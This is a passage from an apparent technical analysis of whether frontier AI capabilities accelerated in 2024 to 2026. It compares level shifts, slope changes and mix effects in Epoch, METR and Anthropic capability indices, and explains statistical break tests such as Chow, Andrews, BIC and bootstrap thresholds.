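Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it was not a frontier model and did not change the slope ratio. Anthropic applied the same rule in May to Opus 4.8, which scored 155.5 on only 11 evaluations, between Opus 4.7 (154.1) and Mythos Preview (158.3). Under this rule, no model scoring below Mythos Preview could count against the apparent acceleration.

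That rule has a large effect. If the old line is held fixed and a new line starts from it at Opus 4.6's release date, fitting the new line to Mythos Preview alone gives a rate of about 48 points a year, 3.6 times the old rate. Including Opus 4.7, which followed the old trend, lowers the new rate to about 32 points a year, 2.3 times the old rate, and removes half of the apparent speed-up.

### Rival readings of the jump

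The jump in scores with Mythos Preview may reflect the model's unusual size rather than faster progress. The Substack essay on the jump cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models. If the jump came from a larger training run, Anthropic's scores should return to roughly their old pace of growth once its training compute does. Anthropic attributed the gains to human research after interviewing the people involved, and said it could not publish the details.

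Another reading is that the tests exaggerate the jump. A developer may train harder on the abilities its own benchmarks measure, which would raise an index made mostly of internal benchmarks above an independent one. Pass-or-fail results can also exaggerate a jump. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* notes that Opus 4.6 had already come very close, so being first to finish did not require a large gain in ability. This makes one of the more impressive results in the system card weaker evidence of a jump, but it doesn't affect the AECI score, which combines many tests.

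The earlier trend had been steady, and Anthropic expected a meaningful departure from it to be detectable even with few points. The gap of 5.8 points is more than three times the standard error of 1.7, so Mythos Preview was probably well above the old trend. If progress had sped up, the first model of the faster period would look like this, but it is unclear whether later models will stay above the old trend.

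Opus 4.7 doesn't rule out acceleration either. It came out only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for that model to have contributed much to it, and it belongs to the smaller tier. Anthropic could have found a faster way to improve its largest models and still released an on-trend Opus model. Opus 4.7 is better evidence against the claim that progress had sped up on every model Anthropic built in the spring of 2026.

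*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also works out what a lasting change would mean. It assumes that the time horizon had been doubling every three months and that progress then became three times as fast, so that the horizon doubled every month. Starting from an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview, seven more doublings give about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The paper does not consider this likely and says Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. METR's November estimate has since ruled out the extreme version, putting public models at up to 27 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Mythos Preview was never public and METR's tasks had become harder, but neither comes close to explaining a 400-fold difference.

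The starting figure of 87 hours was also sensitive to the choice of conversion. It comes from converting the slope ratio of 4.28 into 8.6 months of normal progress, or nearly three doublings of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. For the same two models, Epoch's rough conversion of five index points to a doubling turns the eight-point gain read off the chart into 1.6 doublings, which gives about 36 hours.

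Other measures can help when an index has so few points. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold rate in the first part of 2026. These figures seem to support a speed-up, but the last one is extrapolated from a few months, so it has the same weakness as a two-model slope. Todd also attributes much of the rise in the growth rate to the growing share of Anthropic, whose revenue was already growing much faster than OpenAI's.

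The practical argument for acting on a single jump is that confirming it takes months. Suppose Anthropic's rate had doubled from 13.6 to 27.2 points a year, with a new frontier model every two months and a standard error of 1.7 points in each score. A rate estimated from two models would have a standard error of 14 points a year, about as large as the increase. Three models would reduce it to 7, and four models over six months to about 4.6, small enough to detect the change fairly reliably if the errors were independent. At the doubled rate, those six months would contain a year's worth of progress at the old pace. A safety team therefore has good reason to investigate the first large jump immediately, by interviewing researchers and checking the benchmarks, while treating the slope ratio as nearly worthless for forecasting.

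Anthropic also wrote in April that it did not know whether the trend would continue. By September it interpreted the jump as a one-time event. But according to Globaia, METR found in a review from August to October that progress inside Anthropic was about twice as fast as before.

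## Jumps, slope changes and changes of mix

A level shift is a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old rate, while a slope change is a lasting change in the rate. The two can produce the same fitted line but lead to very different forecasts. A change of mix, in which a fast-growing series takes over from a slow-growing one, can also steepen the fitted line, even if neither series' growth rate has changed.

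### The equations

Let y be an index score such as the ECI, t the time in years and T the date of the change.

- Level shift: y = a + bt + c × S(t), where S(t) is 0 before T and 1 afterwards
- Slope change: y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − T)
- Change of mix in a total: Y = A₁e^(g₁t) + A₂e^(g₂t)
- Change of mix in a record: y = max(a₁ + b₁t, a₂ + b₂t)

In a level shift, the score rises by c once and the rate stays at b. In a slope change, the score rises by b + d a year from T onwards, without a jump. The last two equations have no T, because every series in them keeps its own rate throughout. The total or the record speeds up only because its make-up changes.

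Suppose an index has risen by six points a year for a long time and an analyst fits one line to the last two years. If the observations are evenly spaced, the fit gives growth a fraction s of the way through the window a weight of 6s(1 − s), so a jump of c points there adds 6s(1 − s) × c/L to the fitted slope over L years. A jump of eight points in the middle of the two-year window adds six points a year and doubles the fitted rate to 12. The fitted rate is also 12 if, at the same moment, growth instead speeds up from 6 to 18 points a year, or a new leader rising at 18 overtakes one rising at 6.

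| What happened a year ago | Fitted rate over two years | Gain in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 8 points, rate unchanged at 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Rate rose from 6 to 18 | 12 | 18 |
| A lab rising at 18 a year overtook one rising at 6 | 12 | 18, if the new leader keeps its pace |

Extending the fitted line gives a gain of 12 points, which is wrong in all three cases.

### Reasoning models: a jump and a slope change

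In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of written steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability. On three of them, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, two separate straight lines performed best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as fast.

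Epoch AI later fitted the same pair of lines to the ECI alone, using the models in each group that set a record for that group. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6.4 points a year. The line for the thirteen reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises by 14.2. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points, or nearly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

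If the change had been only a jump, reasoning models would have kept improving by 6.4 points a year and would have reached about 148 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, so the rate did rise.

How much the rate rose is less certain, because the older trend line depends heavily on GPT-4. That model came out almost a year before the next one in the group and accounts for 58% of the spread in release dates that determines the slope. Its score is also uncertain, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Without GPT-4, the scores of the other nine non-reasoning models rise by about 11 points a year, which makes the new rate only 1.3 times the old one instead of 2.2 times. The jump stays at about five points. Epoch's finding of a jump is therefore better established than its finding of a faster rate, although the change in rate matters more for forecasts.

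A bent line leaves out the jump, because its two segments have to meet. If the data contain a jump, the bent line has to absorb it somewhere. One way is to bend too early. Two lines with a jump of c and a slope difference of d, extended backwards, meet at

T − c/d

With Epoch's figures, c/d is 4.7/7.8, or about seven months, which puts the meeting point in early February 2024.

If the analyst sets the breakpoint at the right date, the jump distorts the estimated rates instead. In the fits below, the first row uses Epoch's two groups and the last uses older data. The other rows use the 18 models that led the whole field from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

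| Fit | Date of the change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate lines | September 2024, with a jump of 4.7 points | 6.4 | 14.2 |
| Bent line, date chosen by the fit | end of February 2024 or earlier | 0.7 | 15.8 |
| Bent line, date fixed at o1-mini's release | September 2024 | 7.4 | 16.8 |
| Epoch AI's bent line, data from December 2021 | April 2024 | about 8 | about 15 |

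The 0.7 in the second row means little because it comes from only two models. Both bent lines through the 18 models overstate the rate after the change, because part of a one-time jump appears as a yearly gain. In Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the source of the last row, the pace nearly doubles five months before the release of the first reasoning model.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises two objections to the idea that reasoning explains the faster growth of METR's time horizon. The first is that a bent line puts the start of the faster trend around February or March 2024, many months before o1-preview. The second is that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. The first objection can be answered with the formula above, since a jump in September moves the bend back by about that much. The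 second is harder to dismiss. On the ECI, the best non-reasoning score rose from 126.5 to 137.6 in the year to GPT-4.5's release, so something besides reasoning probably sped up progress in 2024. Epoch AI also notes that, over the same few months, labs scaled up the computing power used to answer questions and made heavier use of reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

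Anthropic's jump with Claude Mythos Preview presents the same choice. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the AECI with several trend lines. METR's line has a slope change and no jump, and rises by 29 points a year after the change. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the points quite well. Since the old rate was about 15 points a year, the new one would be about 24 instead of 29. A jump with no change of slope no longer fits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump with no change of slope could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models alone, but argues that the scores of its unreleased models rule this out.

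### Revenue: growth from a change of mix

The combined revenue of frontier AI companies can accelerate even if no company's revenue does. Suppose firm A has revenue of 10 that multiplies by 3.5 each year, and firm B has revenue of 1 that multiplies by 10 each year. Their combined revenue multiplies by about 4.1 in the first year and 4.9 in the second, because firm B makes up a growing share of the total.

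| Year | Firm A | Firm B | Total | Growth of the total | B's share at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – | – |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1 times | 9% |
| 2 | 122.5 | 100 | 222.5 | 4.9 times | 22% |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4 times | 45% |

Neither firm's growth rate changes. The total's growth factor is the average of the two firms' factors, weighted by their shares of revenue at the start of the year. In year 3 this is 0.55 × 3.5 + 0.45 × 10, or about 6.4. Firm B starts year 4 with 70% of the revenue, and the total grows about eightfold. The total's growth approaches tenfold a year but never exceeds it.

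If a total is the sum of parts that each grow exponentially at a steady rate, its growth rate rises over time unless all the parts grow at the same rate. In continuous time, the total's growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of the total. When the rates differ, the total curves upwards on a logarithmic chart even though the line for each part is straight.

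Todd attributes much of the recent rise in the industry's revenue growth to such a change of mix, since OpenAI had been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic by a factor of about ten. We can check this roughly with a weighted average. For revenue to grow by a factor of 4.7 in 2025, Anthropic must have started the year with between 12% and 24% of it, depending on whether OpenAI grew by a factor of four or three. For the annualised factor of 8 in early 2026, Anthropic would have needed a starting share of about 70%. Todd says Anthropic had only just caught up with OpenAI by the spring, so its share at the start of the year must have been well below 70%.

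A change of mix therefore can't explain all of the 2026 figure. Anthropic's own growth also sped up, at least briefly. Todd reports that its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times, but doubts that this can last because there isn't enough computing power to serve the demand.

The forecast depends on whether the two firms' growth rates are independent. If they are, the industry's growth should settle near Anthropic's usual tenfold rate as Anthropic comes to make up most of the total. But some of Anthropic's growth may have come from taking customers from OpenAI, which it can't keep doing once it has most of the market. In that case its growth would fall towards OpenAI's, and the apparent acceleration of the industry would fade. Todd leaves open whether the growth rates are independent.

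### The frontier as a race between labs

The frontier of an index is a record, so it follows the last of the four equations. When one lab overtakes another, the frontier takes on the new leader's slope. If every lab's score follows a straight line, a lab that starts behind can take the lead only if its line is steeper, so each change of leader makes the frontier steeper.

In November 2026 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this explains much of the recent history of the ECI. According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 speed-up happened at OpenAI, which then led for long enough that its trend and the frontier's were nearly the same. Anthropic's trend changed only in late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled. Anthropic had been improving a little faster than OpenAI before either change, so it was also faster after both and eventually caught up.

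The frontier's speed has not quadrupled, so it did not double twice. Each lab sped up once. Nostalgebraist therefore asks whether both OpenAI's and Anthropic's changes came from the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which happened later at Anthropic. Many people instead credit Anthropic's change to AI coding agents that help its researchers. Nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's change in 2024, because agents were not good enough then.

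Epoch AI's table of scores, which runs to August 2026, allows a test. The rates below are least-squares fits to each lab's models that scored higher than anything it had released before.

| Lab | Period | Models | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to April 2026 | 10 | 14 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 to September 2025 | 9 | 12.5 |
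| Anthropic | September 2025 to June 2026 | 6 | 19 |
| Anthropic, without Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to May 2026 | 5 | 16 |

The data support the claim about timing. Anthropic's scores follow a fairly straight line through 2024, while OpenAI's jump by 7.6 points in five weeks, from the August version of GPT-4o to o1-mini, and then rise quickly. OpenAI also set 10 of the 13 reasoning-model records on Epoch's frontier, so the faster trend after September 2024 came mostly from OpenAI's models.

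The claim that each lab's pace doubled has less support. OpenAI's rate rose sevenfold on these figures, but that ratio is no more reliable than a doubling. The earlier rate comes from only four models and starts at GPT-4, which scored 13 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the window opens just after this large jump, it gives a lower rate than an earlier start would.

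Anthropic's rate rose by a factor of 1.5, or 1.3 without Claude Fable 5. The later rate is estimated from six models, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 27 points a year. That includes the old rate of 12.5, so the table alone doesn't establish that Anthropic sped up. Newer scores make a speedup more likely. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by the end of November, 27 points above Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 14 months earlier. That is at least 23 points a year, almost twice the old rate, but the calculation uses only two models and ends on a record score.

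A change of leader can also happen inside one company. dprkay found that Anthropic's recent Opus models were improving by about 35 points a year on the AECI, compared with 27 to 29 for its larger Mythos models. Those rates can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Opus may be improving faster partly because Anthropic can now train it on the output of Mythos models, which helps it catch up without raising the company's frontier.

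### A late-arriving method or a new cause

The timing of Anthropic's progress counts against Nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. It scored 141.8, which was 7.5 points above Anthropic's previous best and less than a point behind OpenAI's o1. Over the next seven months, Anthropic's best score rose at under 9 points a year, slower than its long-run trend. If reasoning had sped up Anthropic's progress as soon as it arrived, the slope should have changed in early 2025. The explanation could still be right if the scale of the reinforcement learning mattered more than its first use, but supporting that would require evidence that Anthropic scaled up much later than OpenAI.

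Comparing labs is one way to separate the two explanations. A method that OpenAI adopted in 2024 should not speed up OpenAI again in 2026, whereas AI assistance with research should help OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same time, since both have strong coding agents. Grendel1209 (2026) makes this argument in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, using figures that OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI coding tools about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 counts this against the view that AI assistance has doubled Anthropic's pace.

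It is unclear whether OpenAI's ECI scores show a second speed-up. Its record scores rose by about 20 points a year from October 2025 to April 2026, up from about 13 over the previous year. But OpenAI then set no new record before mid-August, and if the window runs to that date, the gain since October is again about 13 points a year.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of its training, offers another test. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A late start on reasoning would therefore raise benchmark scores without changing the trend in loss. Faster research in general, whether from AI assistance or more staff, should eventually improve both.

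A change in the loss trend would not be enough to show that AI assistance caused it. METR found a speed-up in OpenAI's published loss figures around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes most of it to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the resulting model, codenamed Spud, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. Gw considers this the default explanation, which should be ruled out before a new cause is credited. If gw is right, the loss should fall quickly while OpenAI catches up and then return to a slower trend.

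Tasks that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted could also help. In Epoch AI's April study, the one measure that showed no acceleration was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no other tools. Epoch suggests that training has not focused on this kind of task. If Anthropic's scores on such benchmarks also began rising faster in late 2025, that would suggest that reinforcement learning was not the only cause. The test is weak, though, because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning models.

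Both explanations could be right for different periods, with a late-arriving method starting Anthropic's speed-up and AI assistance sustaining it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the current speed-up to AI assistance, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra interprets the assessment the same way in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

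The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. Scaling up reinforcement learning raises the rate of progress only while its share of training compute is growing, and dprkay thinks that share may already be too high to double again. Once the share stops growing, progress from that source should slow, and the slope change will look in hindsight like a drawn-out level shift. If AI assistance is the main cause and keeps improving, the slope should rise again at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

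## Statistical tests for a trend break

Two lines always fit a series at least as well as one, because the extra parameters cannot raise the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total squared distance between the data and the fitted line. A test for a trend break therefore checks whether the RSS fell by more than chance would explain. The evidence for a break must be much stronger if the analyst picked the date that gave the best fit than if the date was fixed before anyone looked at the scores.

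### A date fixed in advance

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out the standard test for whether two groups of observations belong to the same line. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after the date, and compares the two RSS values:

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [RSS₂ / (n − 2k)]

RSS₁ is the RSS of the single line, and RSS₂ is the combined RSS of the two separate lines. Here n is the number of models, and k is the number of coefficients in each line, which is 2 (an intercept and a slope). The top of the fraction is the reduction in RSS per extra coefficient, and the bottom is the variance of the scatter around the two lines. If there is no break, F is usually close to 1.

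In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, for example, eighteen models held the top score in turn, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A natural date to test for a break is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

| Line | Models | Points a year | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line through all models | 18 | 13.6 | 166.7 |
| Models before 12 September 2024 | 5 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
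| Models from 12 September 2024 | 13 | 14.2 | 14.7 |

The two separate lines have a combined RSS of 19.3, so F = [(166.7 − 19.3) / 2] / [19.3 / 14], or about 53. With 18 models and no break, F would exceed 3.7 only 5% of the time.

Most of that F value comes from GPT-4, which the single line misses by nine points. Without GPT-4, the single line's RSS is 30.9, the two lines' RSS is 14.7, and F falls to 7.1, still well above the 5% threshold of 3.8 for 17 models.

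Chow's F can be high because of a jump, a change of slope, or both. To separate them, an analyst can first fit two parallel lines, which allow only a jump, and then let the slopes differ. Without GPT-4, allowing a jump lowers the RSS from 30.9 to 15.1 (F = 14.7), and then allowing the slopes to differ lowers it only to 14.7 (F = 0.3). The break in these 17 models is almost entirely a jump. However, the four models before the break came out within four months of each other, so they give little information about the earlier slope.

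The test also assumes that the date was fixed in advance. The release of the first reasoning models is a better choice of date than most, since it marks a change in how models work. But if those models' scores had been in line with the old trend, few people would have tested that date. A change that a developer announces before publishing any scores would fit the assumption better.

### A date chosen from the data

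Often the analyst has no break date in mind and tries every possible one. This makes false alarms much more common, as does scanning several windows for the most striking rate. With 18 models and at least three on each side of the break, there are 13 places to put it, and so 13 overlapping chances of a misleadingly high F. An analyst who reports only the date with the highest F and compares that F with the usual threshold will find breaks in many trends that are actually straight.

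The remedy is to compare the largest F with what the largest F would be if there were no break. According to the website of EViews, a statistics package, Quandt proposed using the largest value in 1960. Nobody knew its distribution in general until Andrews derived it in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected thresholds, which depend on how much of the series the analyst searches. For a line with two coefficients and a long series, the 5% thresholds are:

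| Part of the series searched | Threshold for the largest F |
|---|---|
| The middle date only | 3.0 |
| Middle 20% | 4.6 |
| Middle 40% | 5.2 |
| Middle 70% | 5.9 |
| Middle 90% | 6.4 |

Analysts commonly search only the middle 70% of dates, because near the ends a line through two or three models can have almost any slope, which makes F erratic. In the example without GPT-4, the largest F over all dates is at least 7.1, which is still above 5.9, but by a much smaller margin than for a single date.

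A test can also use the average F over all dates instead of the largest. According to Stata's manual, tests that use the average have much more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real break. The average works best when the change is small, but it does not show when the break happened, which most people looking for a break in AI progress want to know.

### Several breaks, and lines that must meet

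AI progress may have changed pace more than once. In 1998, Bai and Perron extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. For each number of breaks, their procedure compares every way of dividing the series into segments above a minimum length and keeps the one with the lowest total RSS. Further tests check whether each additional break improves the fit by more than chance would.

The ECI frontier has too few models to support much more than one break. With 18 models and at least three in each segment, there are 13 ways to place one break and 55 ways to place two. Fitting two breaks also requires estimating eight numbers from 18 scores: six coefficients for the three lines and the two break dates.

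Bai and Perron's method lets the lines jump at each break. Segmented regression instead fits two segments that must meet at the break. For each candidate date, least squares finds the intercept and both slopes together, and the candidate with the lowest residual sum of squares becomes the breakpoint. Epoch AI first fitted the two lines separately and then moved the second one until they met. A reader pointed out that fitting both at once would be better, and the correction moved Epoch's breakpoint by one day.

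To decide whether the bend is worth having, analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, and the fit with the lower BIC is preferred. The first term falls as the fit gets closer, and the second adds ln n for every parameter. A straight line has two parameters. A bent line has four if the analyst chose the breakpoint from the data, because the breakpoint then counts as a parameter. For 17 models, the bend therefore has to lower the RSS by at least 28% to be preferred, and for eight models by 41%.

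The penalty for extra parameters addresses a common objection to bent lines, that their extra freedom lets them fit the last point exactly. An exact fit to that point lowers the residual sum of squares (RSS) enough to outweigh the penalty only if the point is far from the old line compared with the scatter of the other points.

### Thresholds for a time trend

Andrews's thresholds are not reliable for the trend lines used to measure AI progress. They assume that the explanatory variable behaves the same way throughout the series. Time only increases, so using it as the variable changes the distribution of the largest F statistic. The distribution changes again if the two lines have to meet at the break. The thresholds are also meant for long series, but a frontier has one or two dozen models.

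Correlated errors can also inflate the F statistic for a change in slope, by a factor of up to 1.9 if the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.3. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the usual thresholds perform poorly when the scatter changes over time or the explanatory variables are strongly persistent.

Simulation avoids most of these problems, because the analyst can build the threshold from the series at hand:

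1. Fit one straight line to the real scores, and estimate the scatter and the correlation between neighbouring errors.
2. Create an artificial series with the same release dates by adding random errors of that kind to the straight line.
3. Search the artificial series for a break exactly as in the real one, and record the largest F.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The value that the largest F exceeds in 5% of the artificial series is the threshold.

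The artificial series have no breaks, so any break the search finds in them is a false alarm. If the real series contains only record-setting models, the simulation should also generate models that fall short of the record and then discard them.

O'Reilly and Whelan recommend the wild bootstrap, which reuses the actual errors but multiplies each one by a random number, such as +1 or −1. A period with large errors therefore keeps large errors in every artificial series. This handles errors whose size changes over time, but the random multipliers remove any correlation between neighbouring errors, so an analyst who suspects both problems has to model the correlation separately.

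### Epoch AI's break in April 2024

Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis of the ECI is the best-known test of this kind. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021, kept the 17 models that set a record, and tried 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates. The best breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

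A straight line through the 17 scores has an RSS of 237, and the bent line has an RSS of 138. The BIC falls from 50.4 to 47.0, even with the penalty for the bent line's two extra parameters.

The F test gives weaker support for a break. For the one added slope, F is (237 − 138) / (138 / 14), or about 10. If Epoch had fixed the date in advance, the 5% threshold would be 4.6, and an F of 10 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Epoch searched for the date, which raises the threshold to roughly 9.4 for 17 evenly spaced models with independent errors, so an F of 10 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Even a modest correlation between the errors of successive models would make the result statistically insignificant.

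The scatter is also much larger among the early models. The five models released before 2024 account for 78% of the bent line's RSS, and their average squared error is about eight times that of the later twelve. Epoch warns that its scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. GPT-3.5, for example, has an interval from 104 to 122. Because these early models determine the slope before the break and contribute most of the noise, the usual F test is unreliable for this series.

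Epoch also checked its result by resampling. It drew 2,000 sets of 17 models from the original 17, with replacement, and refitted both lines to each set. The bent line had the lower BIC in about 80% of the sets. The 90% interval for the slope ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint was 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

Resampling shows whether an apparent bend in the trend depends on a few models. Estimating how often a straight trend would produce such a bend requires simulating data from a straight line, because every resampled set is drawn from data that already contain the bend.

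The estimated breakpoint of 8 April is very uncertain. Moving it to 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, raises the residual sum of squares by 15%, from 138 to 159. With so few models, ruling out a date would take a rise closer to 35%. The April date is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up before reasoning models.

One entry probably also moved the breakpoint too early. Epoch's December table lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, with a score of 132.3 and a release date of 24 May 2024. Epoch's later table lists a May version, which scored 127.2, and a September version, which scored 132.7. The December score seems to belong to the September version, which would not have set a record because o1-mini had already scored higher. Replacing Gemini 1.5 Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the 17 models moves the best breakpoint to mid-May 2024 and slightly strengthens the evidence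 for a bend, with an RSS of 261 for the single line and 141 for the bent line.

### METR's break: spring or autumn 2024

Epoch applied the same method to METR's time horizons and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. The LessWrong essay that questioned whether reasoning models explain METR's faster trend estimated a median breakpoint of late April 2024 (2024.31). This estimate came from refitting the bent line thousands of times, each time with a random 20% of the models removed. The middle half of the breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024. The 5th percentile was the start of 2023, and the 95th was mid-May 2024.

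The two analyses disagree mainly because Epoch's table dates three old models by later versions. It lists GPT-4o under its November 2024 version, although OpenAI first released the model in May. By November, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached twice GPT-4o's time horizon, so GPT-4o no longer counts as a record. The table lists GPT-3.5 under a September 2023 version, which came out after GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 doesn't count as a record either. It dates GPT-2 to November 2019, when the largest version came out, instead of February.

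The horizons in Epoch's table give the following results with each set of dates:

| Release dates | Records | Best breakpoint | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Epoch's table | 15 | early October 2024 | 200 days | 140 days |
| First release of each model | 17 | mid-May 2024 | 225 days | 135 days |

The first row, with a speed-up of about 43%, is close to Epoch's published result, and the second, with a speed-up of about 70%, is close to the essay's. GPT-4o has the largest effect on the date of the bend. Its horizon was barely longer than GPT-4 Turbo's six months earlier, and the next record-setting model doubled it within six weeks. Restoring GPT-4o creates a flat stretch that ends in May, which moves the bend to May.

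First release dates are the better choice for a trend of frontier models, because people could use a model of that ability from then on. These dates favour a spring breakpoint, but moving it to early October raises the RSS by only about 15%, so METR's data cannot show whether the trend broke in spring or autumn.

The essay's spread of breakpoint dates is also too narrow, because its refits share most of their models, just as Anthropic's AECI refits share most of their benchmarks. A commenter on the essay with long experience of this kind of regression predicted that the breakpoint would vary by several months, and the long tail of dates back to 2023 supports that.

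### Whether the BIC is arbitrary

The essay used the BIC to show that a bent line fits METR's data better than a straight one. Another commenter called the BIC a somewhat arbitrary way to favour simple fits. They suggested starting with subjective odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and updating them by how much better the bent line predicts the data.

The BIC does nearly the same thing. Half the difference between two BIC values approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the number that multiplies the starting odds. Epoch's difference of about 3.5 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7. Someone who began at 4 to 1 against a bend should end at about 1.4 to 1 in favour, a probability of 59%. Someone who thought a bend and no bend equally likely should end at 85%. The BIC doesn't include starting odds, so analysts who choose the model with the lower BIC are assuming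 that those odds are even.

The objection has more force when it comes to the breakpoint. The theory behind the BIC assumes that every parameter has a definite value, and a breakpoint has none if the trend never broke. Counting it as one parameter is only a convention. Epoch's result survives a stricter count but not a much stricter one:

| Charge for the breakpoint | BIC of the bent line | BIC of the straight line |
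|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 47.0 | 50.4 |
| Two parameters | 49.8 | 50.4 |
| Three parameters | 52.6 | 50.4 |

The BIC's usual penalty for extra parameters is also too low to prevent false alarms in short series. For 17 evenly spaced models with independent errors and no break, a bent line has a lower BIC than a straight one roughly 15% of the time. A lower BIC alone is therefore weaker evidence of a break than it seems. The BIC is more useful for comparing several candidate curves than for showing that a break happened. Epoch AI's April 2026 study used it this way, first choosing between a straight and a bent line and then comparing the chosen line with other curves.

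### How long a break takes to detect

A test can also miss a real break, especially a recent one. Ho and colleagues studied this with simulated data. In one example, they generated 600 models over ten years, with capabilities that rose steadily until a chosen date and then twice as fast, and 30 benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the old pace. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores below 5% or above 95%. They then estimated capabilities from the remaining scores, fitted a bent line to the frontier, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

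With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The simulations also covered speed-ups of four and eight times, different amounts of noise, and cases in which only some models accelerated:

- Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.
- If every model sped up, detection was 27% faster than if only a quarter of them did.
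- The size of the speed-up hardly mattered.

The last result surprised the researchers. It may have occurred because the benchmarks in the simulation did not get harder any faster, so rapidly improving models soon scored above 95% on many of them, and those scores were lost.

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method always found it, only 40% of its alarms would be genuine. The researchers therefore recommend it as a monitoring tool that should prompt further investigation, and describe it as ad hoc. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives the detection time but omits the false alarm rate.

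The rate is high because the rule does not account for uncertainty in the slope ratio. Soon after a breakpoint, the later slope depends on very few models, so chance alone often pushes the ratio above the threshold. The rule can also miss a real change. On the actual ECI data, which ran to November 2025, the method found a ratio of 1.95 at an April 2024 breakpoint, just short of the required 2, so it did not report an acceleration even with 19 months of later data.

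A proper test with a controlled false-alarm rate takes longer. For a long, evenly spaced series in which the lines must meet, the standard error of the change in slope is

√3 × σ / (T × √n × (f(1 − f))^1.5)

where σ is the scatter, T is the length of the window, n is the number of models, and f is the fraction of the window after the break. When the break is recent, f is small and the error is very large. Halving the time since the break makes the error almost three times as large.

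Suppose the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year for three years, with seven record models a year and a scatter of 1.2 points, as it has roughly done since September 2024. The rate then doubles to 28. If the errors are independent, the chances of detecting the change at the 5% level are roughly:

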